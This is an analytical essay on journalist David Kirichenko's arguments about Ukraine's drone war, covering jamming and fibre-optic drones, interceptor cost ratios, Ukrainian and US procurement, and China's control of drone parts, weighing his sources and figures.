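# David Kirichenko on what the United States, NATO and Taiwan should learn from Ukraine's drone war

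## Who David Kirichenko is and how the drone war changed

David Kirichenko is a Ukrainian-American journalist and an Associate Research Fellow at the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank in London. He writes about drones and military artificial intelligence (AI) in Russia's war against Ukraine, and what other countries should learn from it. He advises Western armed forces to adapt, buy and produce weapons as fast as Ukraine does. He also argues that China supplies Russia's drone war while learning from it, and that Taiwan should prepare for the same kind of war. The aim of such preparation is what strategists call deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards.

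The Henry Jackson Society's profile, *David Kirichenko*, dates the fellowship to 2023 and mentions an earlier Mosaic Taiwan fellowship and front-line reporting from the battles for Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. An undated World Affairs Council biography adds a job as a technical program manager at Amazon, an editor's post at Euromaidan Press (an English-language outlet in Ukraine), and volunteer work with Ukrainian refugees. Kirichenko openly wants Ukraine to win.

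Kirichenko mostly writes short policy articles. The Atlantic Council and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), both in Washington, publish many of his pieces on the course of the war. The Lowy Institute in Sydney lists seven of his articles, most of them about drones, and Pacific Forum in Honolulu has also published him. He has written for readers concerned with law in Lawfare and for the Lieber Institute at West Point. He is enthusiastic about Ukraine's drones but has always felt some unease about where they lead. *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025), his Lieber article, warns that innovation at the front is outrunning the regulators. His May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers warns more sharply that an unchecked race for autonomous weapons is eroding the rules that separate civilians from combatants.

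### The October 2024 report

*Military Lessons for NATO from the Russia-Ukraine War*, published by the Henry Jackson Society on 9 October 2024, already contains much of Kirichenko's later argument. He describes Ukraine as a global testing ground where armies and companies find out which weapons work. He argues that many of the important advances come from off-the-shelf commercial technology rather than traditional defence programmes, but that industrial capacity and raw firepower remain necessary because entrenched armies still have to wear each other down. His boldest claim is that what began as the first big drone war is fast becoming the first "AI-driven war."

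Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked shells. Western weapons arrived in instalments, and Russian artillery at times outgunned Ukraine's by ten to one. *Ukraine's digital forces eclipse NATO arms*, published by Euromaidan Press, quotes Kirichenko as saying that Western strategy "kept Ukraine alive but refused to let it win." According to the same report, Ukraine pulled American Abrams tanks back from the front after drones proved able to destroy them, and Western drones often cost three to five times as much as Chinese or Ukrainian ones of similar specification.

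The same account in Euromaidan Press, together with the Henry Jackson Society's summary, yields these recommendations:

- NATO countries should deliver arms to Ukraine faster, and in quantities sufficient for victory.
- They should let Ukraine strike targets inside Russia.
- They should move weapons production and repair to Ukrainian territory.
- They should share intelligence and resources with Ukraine, which would also help it to curb Russian influence in Africa and elsewhere.
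- They should adopt and adapt the technology that Ukraine has developed.

Only the last of these concerns NATO's own forces, and it is the least specific. Later articles made the detailed case for changing how Western countries buy weapons. If Ukraine used drones in place of shells it could not get, an alliance with a good supply of shells has more reason to copy Ukraine's speed of learning than its mix of weapons. Shortages also only partly explain Ukraine's setbacks. The 2024 report ties the failed counteroffensive of 2023 to Western hesitancy. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukrainian drones are cutting Russian logistics and reshaping the battlefield*, still cites the limited supply of Western aircraft and missiles, but adds that Ukraine advertised its intentions and attacked prepared defences without first isolating them.

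### From radio control to cables and software

When the full-scale invasion began in 2022, drones played a supporting role to tanks and artillery. Soldiers used small commercial quadcopters to scout, and adapted some of them to drop grenades. They then began using first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap and usually used only once. A pilot steers the drone using live video from its camera. FPV drones gave ordinary units a precision weapon that they, or volunteers raising money for them, could afford. In February 2024, a Ukrainian officer said that 90 percent of FPV drones came from volunteers or were bought by the units themselves.

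*The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) reported that drones had injured as many as 90 percent of the wounded Ukrainians who reached a stabilisation point during the battle for Chasiv Yar. Both armies had begun to prefer motorcycles to armoured vehicles. Across the whole war, ThePrint, citing Reuters, reports that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to as much as 80 percent in 2025. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov was crediting drones with over 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Drones' role has clearly grown, although Fedorov's figure measures strikes rather than casualties, and he was arguing for an "Army of Robots" at the time.

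Drones were vulnerable because they depend on radio and satellite signals. Russia responded with electronic warfare, jamming those signals or sending false ones. Some Ukrainian pilots lost their signal within a mile of launch. When Russia opened an offensive in the Kharkiv region in May 2024, one Ukrainian brigade lost all its video feeds. Units that had once launched drones from anywhere they liked now had to plan their flights strictly, and pilots around Avdiivka sometimes detoured more than eight kilometres to get past the jammers.

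Jamming also raised the cost of hitting a target with a cheap drone. In 2024, Kirichenko cited figures from Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator. Makarchuk put the hit rate at 30 to 50 percent for most units and as low as 10 percent for inexperienced pilots. At those rates, most units use two or three drones for each hit, and inexperienced pilots use as many as ten.

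Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable thinner than fishing line, which the drone trails back to its operator. Russia was first with these drones, as the Kyiv Independent reported, although Ukraine usually invented and Russia copied. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) traces their first use at scale to August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Those troops depended on a single supply route, which Russian forces watched constantly with fibre-optic drones. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia did in the Kursk fighting, and its forces withdrew in March 2025.

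Kirichenko (2025), in *Fiber optic drones could play decisive role in Russia's summer offensive*, wrote that Russia's campaign of drone attacks on flanks and supply lines eventually forced the retreat. Sutea says only that the drones helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable. Sutea's wording is safer, because an army that depends on one road is in trouble with or without enemy drones.

Once drones were controlled through fibre-optic cable, jammers no longer protected supply trucks, and the kill zone, the belt in which drones can hunt almost anything that moves, grew from a few kilometres to as much as 15 or 20, as Kirichenko wrote for the Lowy Institute. Getting in and out of a position became more dangerous than holding it, and ground robots took over part of the supply work. The cable limits range and snags on trees and pylons, and discarded fibre glints in the sun and can give away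 the launch site. Ukraine still approved more than 80 designs of its own within months of starting to catch up in 2025. Fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. The National Guard is one force among several, so the figure does not describe the whole front.

The other way to counter jamming was autonomy, a drone's ability to do part of its task, such as navigating or following a target, without an operator's control. Usually the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming tends to be worst, so the drone can carry on if the link drops. In theory, a fully autonomous weapon could ignore jamming altogether and would need no cable, as Euromaidan Press explains in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.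 As the title indicates, such weapons did not yet exist.

Kirichenko's 2024 claim about an AI-driven war was premature. Within months, he and Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, wrote for the Modern War Institute that Russian talk of "autonomous flying robots" probably referred to image recognition and terminal guidance, used after a human had approved the strike. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

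The claim looks better in 2026. In *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), written for the Australian site The Strategist, Kirichenko describes Ukrainian drones that lock on to targets more than 100 kilometres away. He also cites a Ukrainian specialist who says that new Russian strike drones with onboard target recognition are already widely used. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in the article that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI-enabled drones and that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front. These figures count firms and products, so they don't show what share of drones carries such software or how widely each product is used.

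According to a summary by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the French institute Ifri (2026) divides the evolution of aerial drones into eight phases. They run from simple reconnaissance tools to partly AI-coordinated weapons, and the evolution set off an electronic warfare race. This outline matches Kirichenko's, but the two accounts are not wholly independent, because Ifri thanks Dignitas, a Ukrainian organisation whose chief executive is also one of Kirichenko's sources.

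The air war over Ukraine's cities has followed the same back-and-forth. Russia attacks them with the Shahed, a long-range one-way attack drone of Iranian design that Russian factories now build under the name Geran. Shooting down hundreds a night with missiles is ruinously expensive, so Ukraine developed cheap interceptor drones that destroy other drones in the air. The relevant measure is the cost exchange, which compares what a defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered models, and Kirichenko (2026) concluded in *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia's upgraded jet drones* that neither side could keep a clear technological lead for long. At sea, Ukraine has driven much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea using sea drones, uncrewed surface vessels that are remotely operated or partly autonomous.

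Kirichenko's policy arguments depend less on any one of these machines than on the adaptation cycle, the time between a problem appearing at the front and soldiers getting a changed product or tactic. In a 2026 article that Open Forum republished as *Ukraine's drones take the fight to Russia*, he calls the ability to complete this cycle quickly "adaptation velocity".

### How to read the interviews

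The articles are based largely on conversations with soldiers, officials, analysts, drone makers and investors, and occasionally on what Kirichenko saw himself. In the Open Forum piece, he mentions watching the Hornet, a strike drone with AI-assisted targeting, hit Russian logistics. This access lets him notice changes at the front early, and official statistics are no substitute for it, but it also biases the reporting toward his sources' views. He reported in 2024 that drone commanders credited their own units alone with holding places like Chasiv Yar, which may be true but is also what drone commanders would be expected to believe. The strongest statements are often quotations, so it is worth checking who is speaking.

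In the Lawfare article of December 2024, Makarchuk *projected* that AI could raise the hit rate of FPV drones from 30–50 percent to around 80. Ten months later, writing for the US Army War College, Kirichenko (2025) presented the same increase as a result, stating in his own voice that AI "has already boosted" accuracy to that level. He may have had new data, but he cites none, and his own reporting gives grounds for doubt. In August 2026 he wrote that not all the early AI targeting systems had proved effective and that buyers needed trusted benchmarks. Until someone publishes measured hit rates, 80 percent is best treated as a forecast by Brave1, a government body with an institutional interest because it exists to promote this technology.

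The phrase "drone wall", for the belt of drones that guards Ukraine's front, has a similar history. In Kirichenko's spring 2026 article for CEPA, Deborah Fairlamb described the wall as mainly defensive but steadily expanding. Fairlamb works for Green Flag Ventures, a fund that invests in Ukraine's defence industry, as Kirichenko discloses. In the piece that Open Forum republished soon afterwards, Kirichenko makes the wall's evolution from a defensive shield into an offensive system his own thesis. This time he gives evidence, including an open-source count of nearly 600 mid-range strikes on occupied territory since the start of the year. Because the claim no longer rests on an investor's word, it deserves more confidence than the 80 percent figure.

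Others with something to sell appear throughout. Serhiy Kupriienko, who says that people cannot manage large groups of drones without automation, runs Swarmer, which makes software for that purpose. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who calls for benchmarks, has a firm, The Fourth Law, that sells AI modules from $150 apiece and would gain if a trusted test ranked them well. Commercial interest can also give people a reason to play down Ukrainian drones. Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, was dismissing a cheap rival to his own products when he compared Ukrainian drone-building to playing with Lego. Kirichenko himself replies in the CEPA article that systems assembled quickly and fielded at scale have had major effects on the battlefield.

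In May 2025 Kirichenko passed on a warning from one of Ukraine's largest drone manufacturers, which he did not name, that on the current course Kyiv would soon be unable to defend itself against the scale of Russian production. The article also urged foreign governments to finance Ukrainian fibre-optic drones, which would mean funding companies like that one. The manufacturer's financial interest does not make its warning false, but it is a reason to give the forecast less weight. Ukraine did expand production, so the warning may have helped prevent the outcome it predicted. Either way, by June 2026 Kirichenko was writing that Russia was advancing only on a very limited scale and that Ukraine appeared to have the upper hand in the drone war.

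## Why Kirichenko wants faster procurement and mass production

Kirichenko thinks Western governments will have learned the wrong lesson from Ukraine if all they do is buy more drones. He made the case in *Drone interceptors are now a priority for Europe*, a Pacific Forum commentary of October 2025, and again in *The Wrong Lesson From Ukraine*, his June 2026 report from a defence-technology conference in North Carolina. He never numbers his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

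1. The enemy soon finds a countermeasure to any successful drone.
2. The speed of an army's adaptation cycle therefore matters more than which model of drone it owns.
3. Western procurement is too slow to keep up.
4. Western countries should therefore copy the links between Ukraine's soldiers, engineers, buyers and investors, and not just buy drones.

Kirichenko reports that Russia responded to Ukraine's interceptor drones by fitting some of its attack drones with sensors and rear-facing cameras and flying them on less predictable routes. Roy Gardiner, an open-source weapons researcher, told him of a Russian system that detects an interceptor's video signal and jams that frequency. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, said that the winner is whoever "can update their technology the fastest."

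Kirichenko draws his criticism of Western procurement mainly from Deborah Fairlamb, the investor at Green Flag Ventures. She says that many Western systems reached Ukraine unprepared for jamming and the loss of GPS, and that Western buying procedures are outdated. Her fund could gain if Western governments changed how they buy.

For the conclusion, Kirichenko relies on Joseph Gagnard, a former US Special Forces soldier who organised the North Carolina conference. Gagnard describes a "transition engine" in which soldiers say what they need, builders make it, contracting experts find a way to buy it and investors pay for expansion. None of the four groups can get a weapon into service alone. Bryan Pickens, a former Green Beret who fought alongside Ukrainian special forces, adds that technology is irrelevant without training. Kirichenko himself says that Ukraine moves ideas between the battlefield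 and the workshop in weeks rather than years. But he mostly quotes people at an invitation-only gathering, and he does not follow any Ukrainian purchase from request to delivery.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

Interceptor drones are Kirichenko's main example of what quick adaptation can achieve. He argues that Ukraine cannot keep firing missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at Geran drones worth "only a few thousand."

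General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put the interceptors' effectiveness at about 70 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine forms dedicated drone command as Russia fires 6,900 drones* (2025). If each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of destroying its target, a kill takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, interceptors. The P1-Sun, a common Ukrainian model, costs roughly $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), so each kill would cost about $4,300 on average.

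By comparison, a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security. The cheapest shot from a surface-to-air missile system costs about $30,000, according to The Insider's *Turning the tide on a budget*.

Kirichenko's price for a Geran is much too low. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites early estimates of $20,000 to $80,000 and uses $35,000. UNITED24 Media reports a figure of about $70,000 from Ukrainian military intelligence. The table shows how much the defender spends for every dollar Russia spent on the drone, generously assuming that missiles never miss.

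| Price of a Geran | Interceptor drones ($4,300 per kill) | Cheapest missile ($30,000) | Patriot ($3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (roughly Kirichenko's figure) | $0.86 | $6.00 | $600 |
| $20,000 | $0.21 | $1.50 | $150 |
| $35,000 | $0.12 | $0.86 | $86 |
| $70,000 | $0.06 | $0.43 | $43 |

Correcting the price strengthens Kirichenko's case for interceptors. If a Geran cost $5,000, interceptors would do little better than break even, but at $35,000 a kill costs about an eighth of the drone's price. The correction weakens his case against missiles in general, because the cheapest ones cost slightly less than a drone at the corrected price, though Patriots still cost far more.

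The figure of 1.4 interceptors per kill is probably too low. Attempts are not independent, because the cloud, jamming or speed that defeats the first interceptor may well defeat the second. If half the targets were easy (95 percent) and half hard (45 percent), the average success rate would still be 70 percent, but a kill would take about 1.6 interceptors. The Insider's own estimate is up to two per Shahed, which would cost $6,000. Syrskyi has also used a similar number, 70 percent in Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*, for the share of Shaheds around the capital that interceptors shot down in February 2026. That share does not show how many interceptors missed.

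Even an accurate price ratio would leave out most of the system. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* that "interceptors themselves do nothing." They need radars, navigation and control systems, which the $4,300 doesn't cover. Hrytseniuk adds that interceptor drones will never replace Patriots, which Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles. A defender also has to weigh the price of a shot against the damage it prevents. If nothing cheaper is in range, a $3 million missile is worth firing at a drone that is about to wreck a power station.

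Shortages are a better argument for mass production than the price ratio, because a military can run out of interceptors, even cheap ones, before it runs out of money. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, and Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months, according to Just Security. In 2025, Ukrainian crews also often ran out of interceptor drones during Russian attacks, and supplies had improved only by March 2026, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Air Defense Units Have Filled the Shortage of Interceptor Drones* reports. Ukraine made 100,000 of these drones in 2025, and by that winter frontline units were receiving over 1,500 a day, according to C4ISRNET (2026).

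CSIS's *Drone Saturation* argues that Russia can gain from the cumulative strain on civilians and air defences, whether or not a particular Shahed hits. Russia is also building faster drones. It now makes about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026). The Insider reported that in spring 2026 Ukraine's interceptors could not yet catch the Geran-5. Faster interceptors will probably cost more, so the favourable cost ratio may not last, as one would expect from Kirichenko's first premise.

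### Why he calls autonomy essential

At 1.4 interceptors per target, stopping a raid by 700 drones would require about 1,000 launches, perhaps within a few hours. Lyuba Shipovich, chief executive of Dignitas Ukraine, told Kirichenko that no one can expect to have 700 operators for 700 drones, and that AI would let Ukraine launch interceptors in swarms. Kirichenko adds that software can follow a swerving target in real time, and concludes that autonomy is "not just preferable but essential." Autonomy would also help interceptors get past the Russian jammer that Gardiner describes.

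"Essential" is too strong if it means doing without pilots. Hrytseniuk spoke in May 2026, just after Russia had launched more than 1,300 Shaheds in 24 hours, and said Ukraine had hit 97 percent of them with all its weapons combined. Three months later Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot. He also quoted the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which makes AI modules, calling the state of drone swarming "overstated."

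Ukraine has instead automated parts of the job. Some interceptors lock onto the target for the last few hundred metres, and Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes a newer model that automated 95 percent of a kill. Hrytseniuk says that interceptors hit far more often this way, and that a person usually supervises and can cancel, but the software does not wait for approval. Remote control also lets pilots fly interceptors from almost anywhere, so Ukraine can make more use of the pilots it has.

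Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of strike drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, although precision remains low. That lends some support to the 80 percent figure Kirichenko took from Brave1, but drones that reach their targets may not hit them accurately.

### How Ukrainian units buy drones

A 2026 Modern War Institute article on Ukraine's methods supports Fairlamb's complaint. Its author, Colonel Rachael Hoagland, is a US Army acquisition officer who spent seven months in Ukraine. She writes that major American systems often take twelve years to acquire and that recent reforms aim for two to five. Ukrainian drone makers revise their software and hardware three or four times a year.

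Hoagland attributes much of that speed to units' control over spending. Brigades receive monthly allocations to spend on what their sector needs. Units also earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment on an online market run by Brave1. On a second marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, units choose from certified products while the state manages the contracts, and their reviews help decide which manufacturers get larger orders. Manufacturers print QR codes on their drones so that a soldier with a faulty one can contact their support team directly at any hour. Hoagland, herself a programme manager, concedes that using people like her as intermediaries only slows procurement.

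CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* gives a similar account, based on more than 50 interviews. It reports that almost 700 Ukrainian frontline units are allowed to buy directly from companies. American combat units have no comparable budget for weapons. Ukraine set up a separate drone budget with simpler rules and kept the old procurement system for tanks, missiles and artillery. Companies pay for their own early development, and the army gets involved once they have a working prototype.

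This supports Kirichenko, but the state does more than his phrase "free to innovate fast" suggests. It tests the drones, approves the list and provides much of the money. Hoagland also warns against copying Ukraine's hardware or organisation charts. She wants quarterly drone funds for American commanders, a single joint marketplace and a direct line to the manufacturer in every contract.

Kirichenko's most dramatic evidence is weaker than his other evidence. At Hedgehog, a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, a small Ukrainian-led team with about thirty drones and AI-powered battle-management software simulated destroying two battalions in a day. The result suggests that the battalions were badly prepared for drones, but it does not show that slow procurement was the reason, since better training or camouflage might have changed the outcome.

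Her production figures don't match, either. She cites a deputy defence minister's plan, announced in January 2026, to make more than seven million drones that year, but later writes that Ukraine is "on track to field ten million," without giving a source. The Cipher Brief reports that manufacturers pledged to deliver eight million FPV drones alone. All three figures are plans, pledges or projections. Hoagland also reports that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day in late 2025, which comes to 3.3 million a year. Seven million a year would be over 19,000 a day, and ten million over 27,000. The seven million figure is safer because it comes from a named official, so long as readers take it as a production target.

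### What the Pentagon has bought

The first big American attempt, the Replicator initiative, was launched in August 2023 and was supposed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. By Hoagland's account, it delivered only hundreds. Its successor for small attack drones is the Drone Dominance Program. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly their drones, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers.

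DefenseScoop reported in March 2026 that, after the first Gauntlet, the Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones, or $5,000 each, with delivery within five months. In June the Department of War said it had ordered all 30,000. The programme's website showed 20,000 that month, of which the military had accepted 1,040, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

By 25 August, 22,320 drones had been ordered and 13,440 delivered. Only three of eleven companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones still awaited inspection. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames a shortage of parts made outside China. At the rate Hoagland gives, Ukraine would use all 13,440 drones in a day and a half.

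All eleven models tested at long distance in the second Gauntlet flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first had managed 10. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more and to pass 200,000 by 2027, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. The two sets of drones were not identical, but such a large improvement in about six months suggests that repeated competition can speed up adaptation even in peacetime factories. Soldiers help to choose the drones, but the money is still controlled centrally, and their units do not get the budgets that Hoagland recommends.

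In November, the Pentagon announced a larger number, more than 25,000 systems for its forces in the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that over 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones. The announcement shows that the United States can buy quickly, particularly for defence, but these systems belong to a different effort and should not count towards Drone Dominance.

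### Whether Ukraine is the right model

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who chaired Ukraine's AI committee from 2019 to 2023, thinks that admirers mistake Ukraine's emergency measures for a deliberate design. In *Ukraine Isn't the Model for Winning the Innovation War*, Goncharuk (2025) says that units began buying for themselves because state procurement had broken down. He argues that this led to corruption at unit level and a "zoo" of incompatible products, many from workshops that could assemble drones but not engineer them. Russia meanwhile concentrated on a few designs from selected large firms.

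He also writes that only 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones reached their targets, so the advertised $500 price understated the cost of destroying a tank. He is right, but at those rates it takes an average of 2.5 to 5 drones, costing $1,250 to $2,500, to get one to its target. Destroying a tank would be cheap even if several drones had to reach it.

Goncharuk's claim that the zoo "cannot be scaled" has held up less well. In March 2026 Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types, twice the February total, according to The Insider. More than 29 Ukrainian companies are licensed to build the same interceptor, the Octopus, which is the kind of standardisation he found missing. Interceptors still vary, with over 150 companies making them, but Hrytseniuk considers that healthy competition. CSIS credits Ukraine's digital platforms with helping to reduce corruption.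 A country that gave units money without certified lists and visible contracts would have the same corruption problem.

The objection that peacetime removes the pressure to adapt is harder to answer. Goncharuk observes that war forces soldiers and manufacturers into a tight feedback loop, which is difficult to sustain without a war. Steckler agrees that America's habits and procedures will be hard to change without an existential threat, and notes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Hoagland suggests letting units win money for drones in military competitions. The idea is ingenious, but nobody knows yet whether prize money can motivate units as the fear of losing a war does.

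Others reply that NATO would not fight as Ukraine does, because it has stealth aircraft and advanced missiles that Ukraine lacks. A chapter on land warfare published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) accepts that a war between the United States and China would begin differently, but raises the question of how long the advanced weapons would last. That question has some force, because in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces fired more than 850 Tomahawk missiles in five weeks, roughly a quarter of the stock, according to The Cipher Brief. They also struggled against Shahed drones after Washington had turned down Ukraine's offer of counter-drone technology. The case for cheap drones is therefore good for air defence and long wars, but weaker for a short war that air power might settle before the missiles run out.

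Kirichenko's own work contains the most awkward objection to his argument. In his mid-2025 article for CEPA, the Ukrainian drone expert Maria Berlinska warned that Ukraine was falling behind in the technological race, as Russia drew on state strategy, heavy research spending and foreign partners. Oleksandr Yakovenko, head of the manufacturer TAF Drones, said that if this continued for two more years, Ukraine would be unable to keep defending itself. Kirichenko wrote that systematic, well-funded advances were outpacing Ukraine's improvised solutions. Berlinska called for a leap in basic and applied science, which a network of small firms serving impatient customers is unlikely to supply.

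Events have so far been less severe than the warning. Berlinska expected Russia to be launching more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day before long. Russia exceeded that number in the May 2026 attack, but averaged only a little over 200 a day from February to April. In March, Ukraine stopped almost 90 percent of incoming drones and missiles, by its defence ministry's count. Yakovenko's two years run until mid-2027.

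The warning undercuts praise of decentralised innovation as a complete system. Russia's state-run Geran programme has produced dozens of modifications, so a centralised system can adapt quickly too, and Kirichenko's first two premises do not favour one kind of organisation over the other. Ukraine fell behind in producing fibre-optic drones. Ukrainians told Hoagland that they had fielded them first, while the Kyiv Independent credits Russia, but Russia built more of them sooner. Ukraine did better with interceptors, where many small firms competed to find designs that worked and the state and foreign governments then paid for them in bulk. Germany alone financed 15,000 of one model. Kirichenko's advice is sound for finding new weapons, but the mass production he also wants depends on long contracts, a secure supply of parts and central funding, which he mostly passes over when he praises free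 innovators.

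## China's hold on drone parts and its exchange of lessons with Russia

Ukraine's drone factories, which Kirichenko wants Western countries to learn from, buy many of their parts from China, as do Russia's. Kirichenko claims that China controls parts both armies need and favours Russia in supplying them. He also claims that China is learning from Russia's war and may one day use the lessons against the United States. The two claims need separate evidence.

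### Whether China favours Russia

Kirichenko's mid-2025 CEPA article relies mostly on Ukrainian statements. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said on 27 May that China had stopped selling Mavics, small quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI, to Ukraine and other European countries while still shipping them to Russia. He also said that Chinese representatives were at production lines in Russia. Ukraine reported that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Oleksii Zhulinsky, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker 3DTec, said that Chinese reels of fibre-optic cable often have hidden defects that make drones fail in flight.

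Trade figures give Zelenskyy some support. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, puts direct drone shipments from China to Russia at $14.5 million over six months, 72 times what Ukraine bought directly. Tollast dates the figures to early 2024, but they are probably from a year earlier, because the newspaper article he cites appeared in September 2023. They also leave out resellers, through whom Ukraine was buying heavily. In October 2023, its prime minister claimed that Ukraine was buying 60 percent of DJI's production.

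China's export rules formally apply to both Russia and Ukraine. DJI suspended sales to both countries in April 2022, and Beijing restricted exports of engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment in 2023, then flight controllers and motors in September 2024. The Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study from October 2025, argues that the 2024 rules hurt Ukraine more because Chinese firms kept supplying Russia indirectly. It cites at least $67 million in parts and materials that went to sanctioned Russian companies for drone production in 2023 and 2024. Yet Ukraine's recorded imports of drone parts reached $135 million in 2024, and from January to May China supplied 89 percent of them by value. These records don't include covert trade, so the totals don't show which side received more.

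Some of Russia's advantage comes from money. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Drones was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory. Another Ukrainian company, Vyriy, found motors easier to get after a Russian customer bought a supplier's production lines to move them to Russia. Neither purchase shows that the Chinese government favored Russia, though Tollast mentions reports that come closer to showing this, in which Chinese authorities pressed companies to restrict sales to Ukraine. Russia clearly has better access, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to Chinese policy.

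The 80 percent figure is harder to check. In *Technology Sharing Powers the Axis of Evil*, an American Spectator article written after mid-September 2025, Kirichenko attributes it to Ukrainian intelligence. Neither article explains which electronics count as critical, or whether the percentage is by number or value. A chip's origin can also be unclear. Tollast notes that STMicroelectronics, a European company whose processors are standard in flight controllers, has expanded production in China. In a US Commerce Department survey he cites, 44 percent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

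Russia also needs Western chips. *The world's pariah states are building their most lethal weapons*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, describes Russia, Iran and North Korea as critically dependent on Western technology. China could therefore supply most of the electronics in a Russian drone without supplying the chips that are hardest to replace. The 80 percent figure is plausible given China's share of the market, but it is an unexplained estimate from one side in the war.

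Zhulinsky's company assembles its own reels, so he was criticising a rival product. Some Chinese parts are defective. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds drone parts at home as China weaponizes supply chain* describes a brigade with thousands of imported drones whose video transmitters were faulty. But when the Snake Island Institute questioned 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, only two complained of defects in Chinese imports, while 12 complained of delays. One of Tollast's interviewees explains the defects by saying that some Chinese producers find it cheaper to replace faulty parts than to test each batch. None of this suggests sabotage, or that Russian buyers get better reels.

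### The parts that are hardest to replace

Twenty-nine of those 30 manufacturers import parts from China. The table combines the Snake Island Institute's account of what Ukraine could make in 2025 with prices from the institute and Tollast.

| Part | What Ukrainian firms do | What they still import | Cost of avoiding China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Motor-G makes nearly 100,000 a month | Magnets, copper wire, winding machines | Magnets at ten times the price, by one expert's estimate |
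| Batteries | Assemble packs | All the cells | Small: packs with Korean or Taiwanese cells cost $90–130, in line with foreign rivals |
| Cameras and thermal sensors | Design and assemble thermal cameras | Lenses and sensors | Several times the price for a camera with no Chinese parts |
| Flight controllers | Design boards, solder parts, install software | Chips and most bare circuit boards | About $180 with a speed controller, against $70 for a Chinese set |
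| Fibre-optic control | Make reels and wind spools | Fibre and most of the electronics | No price given |

Magnets are the worst bottleneck. Drone motors need strong, light magnets made from neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and the alternatives are far too weak. China produces about 90 percent of the world's supply of the main type, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Ukraine has started making motors, but its goal of 400,000 drones a month would require about 1.6 million motors a month, and the Ukrainian manufacturer Motor-G could supply about 6 percent of those.

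Drone motors use little magnet material. CSIS gives 5 to 15 grams per small motor, or 20 to 60 grams for a drone with four. Seven million drones, Ukraine's production target for 2026, would need 140 to 420 tonnes. China made about 300,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, so the higher figure is about 0.14 percent of its output, and Beijing could refuse to sell them and lose little revenue. For Europe, which Tollast expected to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025, 420 tonnes would be about a fifth of production, and carmakers get supplied first.

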